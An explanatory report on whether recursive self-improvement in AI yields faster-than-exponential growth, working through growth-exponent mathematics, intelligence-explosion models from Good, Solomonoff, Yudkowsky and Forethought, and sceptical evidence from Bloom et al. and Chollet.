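# Does recursive self-improvement give faster-than-exponential returns? Growth in AI inputs and growth in AI capability

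## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more to the ones after them. Developers already use AI to write code, run experiments and search for cheaper training methods, so a loop of some kind exists. People dispute its effect on the pace of progress. The loop might make progress faster and faster, give it a steady boost, or weaken as improvements become harder to find.

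The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

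"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good gives a reason to think that a very capable machine could design a better one, but not that the improvement would be large or would help much with the next one. His one quantitative guess was that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This estimates the cost of a single step, but not of any later steps.

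The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he gave an example of how it could fail, in which a 10 per cent gain in one generation of machines yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those gains compound to a total of no more than about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. If every generation instead gains 10 per cent, the fiftieth is 117 times as capable as the machine that began the series. In both series each machine designs a better machine than itself, which is all that Good's reasoning establishes. Even the second series grows only exponentially if each generation takes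 as long to build as the one before.

### What people mean by the phrase

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that people use "recursive self-improvement" with three different meanings. Some, among them Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A single writer may use more than one sense. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of definitions from Good onwards, quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which the AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI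 laboratories merely become more and more productive.

One of these meanings can apply when another doesn't. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down, if the difficulty of new discoveries grew faster than the machines' ability to make them. Feedback could also speed up progress while people still did part of the work. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the laboratories and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they use the term differently.

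This report uses "recursive self-improvement" in its widest sense, to mean any contribution by AI to making better AI, whether or not progress speeds up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on such loops, uses the phrase just as broadly, explicitly including cases where humans do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prefer to avoid the phrase and ask about the narrower idea of self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising without extra researchers, chips, money or anything else from outside the loop. They also dispute Good's argument, pointing out that his explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

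### What goes in and what comes out

A claim about explosive growth must specify what is growing. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, makes this the first component of any singularity hypothesis, which must name the quantity it claims will grow at an accelerating rate. AI has several candidate quantities, and they need not grow at the same rate.

The inputs are what goes into making an AI system. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training sets, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. Training data is the material the model learns from, mainly text, images and code, and now also records of models' own attempts at tasks. Compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, run it or carry out experiments. Researchers' work is also an input, the one that AI has begun to supplement.

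Capability is what comes out: what a system can do, as some stated test or index measures it.

Algorithmic efficiency sits between the two, because better methods get more out of the same hardware. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when half the compute suffices. For example, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, by their figures. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. A laboratory that doubles both its chips and its efficiency has four times the effective compute, but its models are not necessarily four times as good at any particular task.

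### Growth over time and returns to an input

The term "exponential returns" conflates two concepts, growth and returns. Growth describes how a quantity changes over time. It is exponential if the quantity rises by the same percentage every year, and super-exponential if that percentage keeps rising. Returns describe how much more output comes from more input, regardless of when the extra input arrives.

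Economists measure returns by elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity is 1, doubling the input doubles the output. If it is 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.41. If it is above 1, doubling the input more than doubles the output, and the returns are superlinear.

Suppose an input such as training compute doubles every year for ten years. The table shows four hypothetical outputs that each depend on that input in a different way.

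| Year | Input | Output = logarithm of input (base 2) | Output = square root of input | Output = input | Output = square of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Change each year | ×2 | +1 | ×1.41 | ×2 | ×4 |

The input grows exponentially in every case, so the input column alone doesn't show how the output grows. The logarithmic output rises linearly, by one point a year, and each point takes twice as much input as the last. Its elasticity keeps falling, and by the tenth year an extra 1% of input adds only about 0.14% to the output.

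If output is the square root of an input that doubles every year, output grows exponentially, by 41 per cent a year, even though returns to the input diminish. This growth lasts only as long as the input keeps doubling. More generally, an input that doubles every year produces exponential growth in output whenever returns diminish at a constant elasticity.

Squaring the input gives superlinear returns, and by the tenth year the output has passed a million. It still grows only exponentially, because it quadruples every year. In general, if the input doubles once a year and the elasticity is constant, the number of times the output doubles each year equals the elasticity, which here is 0.5, 1 or 2. For the output to grow faster than exponentially, either the elasticity must keep rising or the input must grow at a rising rate, which a feedback loop can cause.

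### Adding feedback

In the table, the input doubles every year regardless of the output. In a loop, part of the output becomes input, so how fast the input grows depends on what the system has produced so far.

That alone does not make growth accelerate. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) shows this with a small example. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and puts a tenth of that output back, so its input grows by 2 units, or 1 per cent. Once the input has doubled to 400, growth of 1 per cent takes 4 units, so the system must produce 40 to keep growing at the same rate. If it produces only 30, growth falls to 0.75 per cent; if it produces 60, growth rises to 1.5 per cent. The system feeds output back into its input in all three cases, but growth accelerates only if doubling the input more than doubles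 the output.

The standard way to write such a loop is a differential equation, that is, an equation for the speed at which something changes:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that contributes to its own growth, for instance algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the amount by which A increases per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall pace, and p, the growth exponent, measures how strongly the current level of A affects its growth. It is an elasticity, meaning that when A is one per cent higher, A increases p per cent faster. Notation varies between papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes r for this exponent, while Davidson and colleagues use r for the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Economists usually build the exponent from smaller parts, starting from a research equation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

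To see what p does, let A start at 1 and let k be 0.1 per year, so that A begins by growing at 10 per cent a year whatever the exponent. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^p and adding up over time gives, for every p other than 1,

A^(1−p) = 1 + (1 − p)kt

When p is 1 the solution is the familiar exponential. Four cases cover the main kinds of behaviour.

| p | A after t years | Kind of growth | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
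|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | Straight line | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1/2 | (1 + 0.05t)² | Quadratic | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | Exponential | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | Hyperbolic | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

With p = 0, A increases by the same amount every year regardless of its level, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With p = 1/2, there is feedback because a higher A brings faster additions, but the additions grow by a smaller percentage than A does, so A's percentage growth rate falls.

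Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows why p = 1 separates slowing growth from accelerating growth. The left side becomes the percentage growth rate, and the right side becomes kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as A rises. If p is exactly 1, A drops out and the growth rate stays at k. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each gain speeds up the next and Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds. With superlinear returns inside the loop, such as an elasticity of 2, the growth rate therefore rises without limit, whereas the same elasticity on an outside input gave a steep but ordinary exponential in the earlier table.

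In the last row, the doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 10 years. A passes 10 after nine years and 100 after nine years and eleven months, and at ten years the formula divides by zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this singular growth, meaning super-exponential growth that, in the model, reaches infinity at a finite date. Under this equation, every exponent above 1 eventually produces singular growth.

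Exponents just above 1 also take A to infinity within a finite time, but much later, and the growth is hard to distinguish from an exponential for a long time. With p = 1.1 and the same starting rate, A reaches infinity after 100 years instead of 10. After the first ten years, A is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for a plain exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy, so it is extremely hard to tell from data which side of such a border a process is on.

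Under other equations, super-exponential growth need not reach infinity in finite time. If a quantity grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent and so on, its growth rate would rise forever, but the quantity would be finite on every date. In a 2019 paper included in Cunningham's collection, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call growth rates that rise without bound but are finite at any given moment a "Type I" growth explosion, and infinite output in finite time a "Type II".

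### Why a model may contain an infinity

People who model singular growth agree that nothing physical will become infinite. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. He treats the infinity as a warning that the process must change before the date at which the model becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the use of these models to the use of exponentials. Biologists describe the early growth of a population with an exponential curve, though they know that food or space will run out, and the curve is useful until then.

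Human population has grown faster than exponentially. In Davidson and colleagues' rounded figures, it was about 200 million in the year 0 and took 1,100 years to double. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing the total to 6.4 billion in 2000. Researchers have fitted this history with hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity in a finite time. According to Sandberg's survey, population growth departed from the hyperbola in the 1970s.

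## The view that self-improvement feeds on itself and outruns an exponential

Human population could follow a hyperbola for so long because more people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993, after finding that over the very long run the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size.

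Those who expect recursive self-improvement to give faster-than-exponential returns think AI could complete a similar loop far more quickly, since copying a program takes much less time than raising a researcher. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper acknowledges that older technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But those tools left much of the work to human engineers, and better chips did not produce more engineers.

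### Faster computers that design faster computers

Ray Solomonoff described an early version of the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The price of computing power was halving about every four years, and he assumed that this pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once machines with human-level ability matched the human computer scientists in total capacity, the price would halve every two years.

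Let c be the size of the community, machines included, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both set to 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first equation adds to the community whatever the budget buys that year. The second makes the percentage growth of computing power per dollar proportional to the size of the community. Setting the constant a to 0.173 gives a doubling every four years while c stays at 1. Together the equations give

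dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the squared term dominates and the growth exponent is close to 2, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. A hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long because falling prices account for most of the growth in c.

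Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that date, and guessed that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. The weak point is the second equation, in which a community of constant size keeps doubling computing power per dollar every four years forever, so ideas never get harder to find. He based this on the succession of new technologies from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and on a few more in prospect. He wrote that beyond those there was only faith based on past performance.

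Writers often use a simpler series in place of this model. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a "speed explosion" and quotes a short version from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers who later marked the article obsolete. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to four years.

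A faster machine is not necessarily more intelligent, and Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, but they reinforce each other. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and also works twice as fast, infinitely many generations fit into the same four years.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applied the argument to minds instead of chips. An AI can use its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed, and the question is how much extra thinking it gets back, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. He compared this return to k in nuclear physics, the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces by causing fissions. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, Yudkowsky described a "fizzle"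 with k below 1, steady growth like that of the world economy with k just above 1, and an explosion with k far above 1.

The time each round takes matters as much as k. The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out promptly, the same k would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Growth is exponential in both cases, and it is never faster than that while k and the length of a round stay constant, however large k is. For an AI to improve faster than exponentially, k must rise or the rounds must get shorter as it improves.

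Yudkowsky expects this because an AI's growing ability would itself set the pace of improvement. He treats Moore's law as a doubling of computer chips' power every 18 months under human engineers. If the engineers ran on those chips, the doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and chip power would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't trust these figures, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. But he argues that a trend measured while researchers worked at a constant speed should not hold once their speed changes. Minds running a million times faster than ours would live through the equivalent of the time from Socrates's birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

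Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence about the returns to better minds, as opposed to faster ones. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and use about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, brains would have shrunk as neural design became more efficient, because they could have done the same work on less energy. Instead they grew. Evolution also didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky infers that intelligence can keep improving without exponentially growing effort, and that an AI directing its own improvement would follow the same curve at a rising speed. He expects the highest returns from better-designed minds, followed by larger or faster minds, and then by more minds of the same kind, since ten chimpanzees can't replace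 one human researcher.

This is good evidence against the claim that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware, but weak evidence about the size of k for AI. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, not for skill at research, and Yudkowsky admits that the fossil record is hard to quantify. The economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent at the time, distrusted reasoning from quantities that nobody had measured. He extrapolated from earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week to month, which would be very fast but still exponential growth.

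### From Jones's equation to a growth exponent

Later models replace k with quantities that economists can try to estimate. Many start from Jones's research equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β is above 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find.

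With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so A's percentage growth rate falls over time. Keeping that rate steady requires a growing workforce. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ L^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if A rises in proportion to L^(λ/β). Each doubling of the workforce then goes with λ/β doublings of A. When the workforce grows exponentially, its cumulative effort doubles at the same pace, so λ/β is also r, the return to research effort.

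Now let AI do all the research, with each copy as good as a human researcher. The amount of research labour depends on how many copies the available chips can run, which is the compute C multiplied by the AI's efficiency. If A now stands for that efficiency, L = CA. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* substitutes this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute held constant, δC^λ is a constant too, and the result has the form dA/dt = kA^p with

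p = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r = λ/β > 1. Ideas still get harder to find, but technological progress now enlarges the workforce searching for them.

The substitution L = CA assumes that people contribute nothing to the research and that each gain in efficiency immediately adds researchers. Critics who model progress in discrete steps reject the second assumption. The substitution also equates efficiency in training a model with efficiency in running it, though the two can improve at different speeds. Algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed for training, whereas the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run each one.

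Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ, because p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r). If r is 1.2 and λ is 1, then p is 1.17 and each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before. If λ is instead 0.3, then p is 1.05 and each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time. Both cases mathematically lead to a singularity, but the second would look exponential for a long time.

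### Software progress on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research, and hold hardware fixed to see whether better software alone could make progress accelerate.

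Their toy model measures research in papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case, and one and a half times as many in the other. The fourth row below continues their two series by the same rule.

| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months taken |
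|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Returns diminish in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time. If the number of papers needed triples each time, the workforce can't keep up and progress slows. If it rises by only 50%, progress speeds up, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. In Jones's equation, λ is 1 because the systems never duplicate work. Tripling corresponds to a β of about 1.6, an r of 0.63 and a growth exponent of 0.4. A 50% rise corresponds to a β of about 0.6, an r of 1.7 and a growth exponent of 1.4.

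Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think that is perhaps similar to the yearly pace of recent AI progress from software and hardware together. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

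The one-month starting point reflects a separate effect, the sudden arrival of a large workforce. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. They guessed that this extra labour could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. This jump happens whether r is above or below 1, so a burst of progress just after automation would not show that progress would keep accelerating. The jump could also be smaller at first, because if an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

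Eth and Davidson's best guess for r on fixed hardware was about 0.5 to 2, so progress could either speed up or slow down. They thought a software explosion was "at least decently likely" if nobody acted to stop it.

### How fast and how far

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds compute for experiments and a ceiling to the simple model. Research in this model needs both thinking and experiments, and the compute for experiments stays constant. A parameter α measures how much the thinking counts, and r becomes λα/β. If λ/β is 1.5 and α is 0.6, for example, r is 0.9 and progress slows. The formula assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for scarce experiments, but people who expect compute to limit the loop disagree.

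They start the simulation when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review, and each doubling of effective compute continues to improve capability as much as it has in recent years. Three uncertain quantities drive the results:

| Quantity | Range in the simulation |
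|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Remaining efficiency gains before the ceiling | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) |

The ceiling is the most speculative of these. Davidson and Houlden estimate that if the first such system takes 10^28 calculations to train, training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matches human learning. They get the rest of the range by listing ways to improve on human learning, such as better data, and they admit to a fair amount of guesswork. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

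They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60 per cent of runs, and within four months in about 40 per cent. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in about 20 per cent of runs, and within four months in about 10 per cent. A "year of progress" here means a year of overall progress at the recent rate, half of which they attribute to added compute. Achieving three years of progress through software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software improvement.

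In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings. That is a tenfold improvement if the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude away, and a little under 500-fold if it is 16 away. From then on growth slows, though it may still be far faster than today. In such a run, growth accelerates only briefly at the start, and much of the speed comes from the initial jump.

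Davidson and Houlden use a rough conversion from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate what six years of progress might mean. A company could go from having 30,000 AIs doing research at the level of top human experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to having 30 million far more capable ones, thinking 120 times as fast as people. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers, but they think it rules out 30 years of progress in a single year unless AI finds a radically new way to advance.

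### More than one research sector

Software is the fastest loop, but AI can also design better chips and help build more of them. In the essay that used the 200-unit example, Davidson and colleagues put the odds that each of these three loops could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. They supported these judgements only with qualitative reasoning.

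*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics for this view. Its model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

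Suppose, as a simplified case, that software and chip design each have an r of 0.6, so neither could sustain acceleration alone. If AI does the research in both, its total labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Doubling research labour then improves software by 0.6 doublings and chips by another 0.6, which together supply 1.2 doublings of labour. Because each doubling of labour leads to more than one further doubling, growth accelerates.

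In a simulation that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 per cent of work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Full automation of software research is a large assumption, and the six-year figure applies only once both conditions hold. Bottlenecks, meaning tasks that hold back the rest, don't overturn the simulation's result as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The prediction therefore depends on the speed of automation as well as the strength of the feedback loops.

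### Efficiency and intelligence

When A measures efficiency, a singularity in A means that the number of AI researchers grows without limit, but none is more intelligent than the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this objection to the whole family of models, which it argues describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely an explosion of labour. The toy model that counts papers has this limitation because no system in it ever gets better at writing them.

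The same paper also defends the models, arguing that they give something of a lower bound. AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper, and would presumably choose whatever mix brought the fastest progress. If efficiency alone is enough for an explosion, the option to improve intelligence too can only help. Developers already turn efficiency gains into greater capability. In Eth and Davidson's examples, they used such gains in GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly to offer similar performance at lower cost, and in GPT-4 to reach higher capability.

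The reply works if AI can already do all the research. Before that point, copies that need less compute may not help much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows this with a model that separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Tadepalli objects to the idea that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

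Research tasks depend on one another, so the tasks left to people limit total output. Using Tadepalli's value for how easily one task can substitute for another, an AI that can do half the tasks can raise research output to at most about 6 times what the human researchers achieve alone, even with unlimited compute. If it can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Efficiency gains bring a laboratory closer to this limit but do not raise it.

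Capability alone isn't enough either, because if the chips can supply only as much research labour as the existing staff, even an AI that can do almost every task only doubles the total. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both capability and the amount of labour the chips can supply to improve fast enough, each with its own version of r above 1, and the pace depends on the slower one. Growth can accelerate without full automation if the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough, even if it never reaches zero.

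## The view that returns diminish and progress needs ever more input

The models that predict an explosion already account for research getting harder, through the exponent β in Jones's equation, but the AI workforce in these models grows fast enough to outweigh the difficulty. Sceptics doubt this will happen, because they think AI researchers will run into the same difficulties as human ones. They expect progress to continue only as long as people keep adding researchers, money and computing power.

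### Ideas get harder to find

The main evidence for this view comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could improve a technology by the same percentage every year, and twice as many would double that percentage. To test whether productivity has stayed constant, Bloom and colleagues took several technologies and divided each one's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the average pay of graduates, so a less talented, lower-paid recruit counts as less than one researcher.

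Their best-known case is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. Over the same period, research spending at 41 chip companies and equipment makers rose enough to pay for 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. The version that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published in the *American Economic Review* gives the same figure. Estimates of the increase range from 8 times, when each company's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, to 352 times, when only Intel and AMD are counted.

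They found similar declines elsewhere:

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| US corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Breast cancer survival (effort counted in clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
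| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

There were exceptions. Research on cotton became slightly more productive if the count includes work on crop protection, and cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, then less productive.

Steady exponential growth in chip density therefore required exponential growth in research. In Jones's equation with λ set to 1, as Bloom and colleagues set it, A grows at the rate δL/A^β. Their figures for chips imply a β of about 0.2. When A grows by 35 per cent a year, A^0.2 grows by 7 per cent a year, so the number of researchers L must also grow by 7 per cent a year to sustain that rate. If L had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation implies that chip density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-million-fold, and that each doubling would by then have taken eight years.

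Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, objects to the word "harder". It points out that chips had become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is not surprising that it takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

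People who expect an explosion also reply, more importantly, that an AI workforce grows with the technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

The chip figures are consistent with this reply. Research effort doubled about four times while density doubled about 21 times, so r, the return to research effort, was about 5. Even with the 352-fold estimate, r was about 2.5. If AI systems running on those chips had done all the research, and their numbers had risen in step with chip density, growth would have accelerated. For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.4 and r is only about 0.3, so growth from the same loop would have slowed down. An explosion is therefore possible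 even when research productivity falls, provided it falls slowly enough. However, the chip calculation overstates the loop's effect, because the research spending also paid for equipment and materials, which an AI workforce would not multiply.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017).

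Chollet argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

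Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only a small and orderly part of all possible problems. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works well for one biased coin. A rule that estimates the bias from earlier tosses does almost as well on that coin after a few hundred tosses, and also works on coins with other biases. In the same way, people can walk on the Moon although nobody evolved there. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, but in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI would need some experience of its surroundings, but said Chollet had given no reason to think that it would need much.

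A Go program can generate its own experience because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Research allows this only partly. But Chollet's claim that the environment, not the brain, limits progress is also too strong. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up their field only 50-fold, because experiments would slow them down. Bottlenecks would then remove most of the gain, but a 50-fold speed-up would still be enormous.

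Chollet's second argument was that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Robots help make better robots, empires use their armies to conquer more territory, and science produces tools for more science. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Since research effort has grown many times over, as Bloom and colleagues found for the United States, this steady progress amounts to linear results from exponential effort. As knowledge grows, scientists need longer training, specialise more narrowly and find it harder to coordinate. Chollet concluded that such systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice".

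Yudkowsky gave the exponential growth of world economic output as a counterexample to Chollet's general claim. It refutes that claim, but it doesn't show that a self-improvement loop can grow faster than exponentially. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed human institutions and the limits of human brains. Every new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas knowledge can be copied from one program to another. People also combine their abilities poorly. For example, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves online.

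Two of Chollet's expectations now look outdated. He described AI systems as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, but a single model can now write software, run experiments and draft papers. In a 2025 remark that the programmer Simon Willison recorded, Chollet said that passing ARC-AGI-1, his own puzzle test for adapting to unfamiliar problems, shows non-zero fluid intelligence. Chollet also expected superhuman AI to take centuries of collective work, and even then to be unable to develop an AI greater than itself. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark wrote that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least below the frontier.

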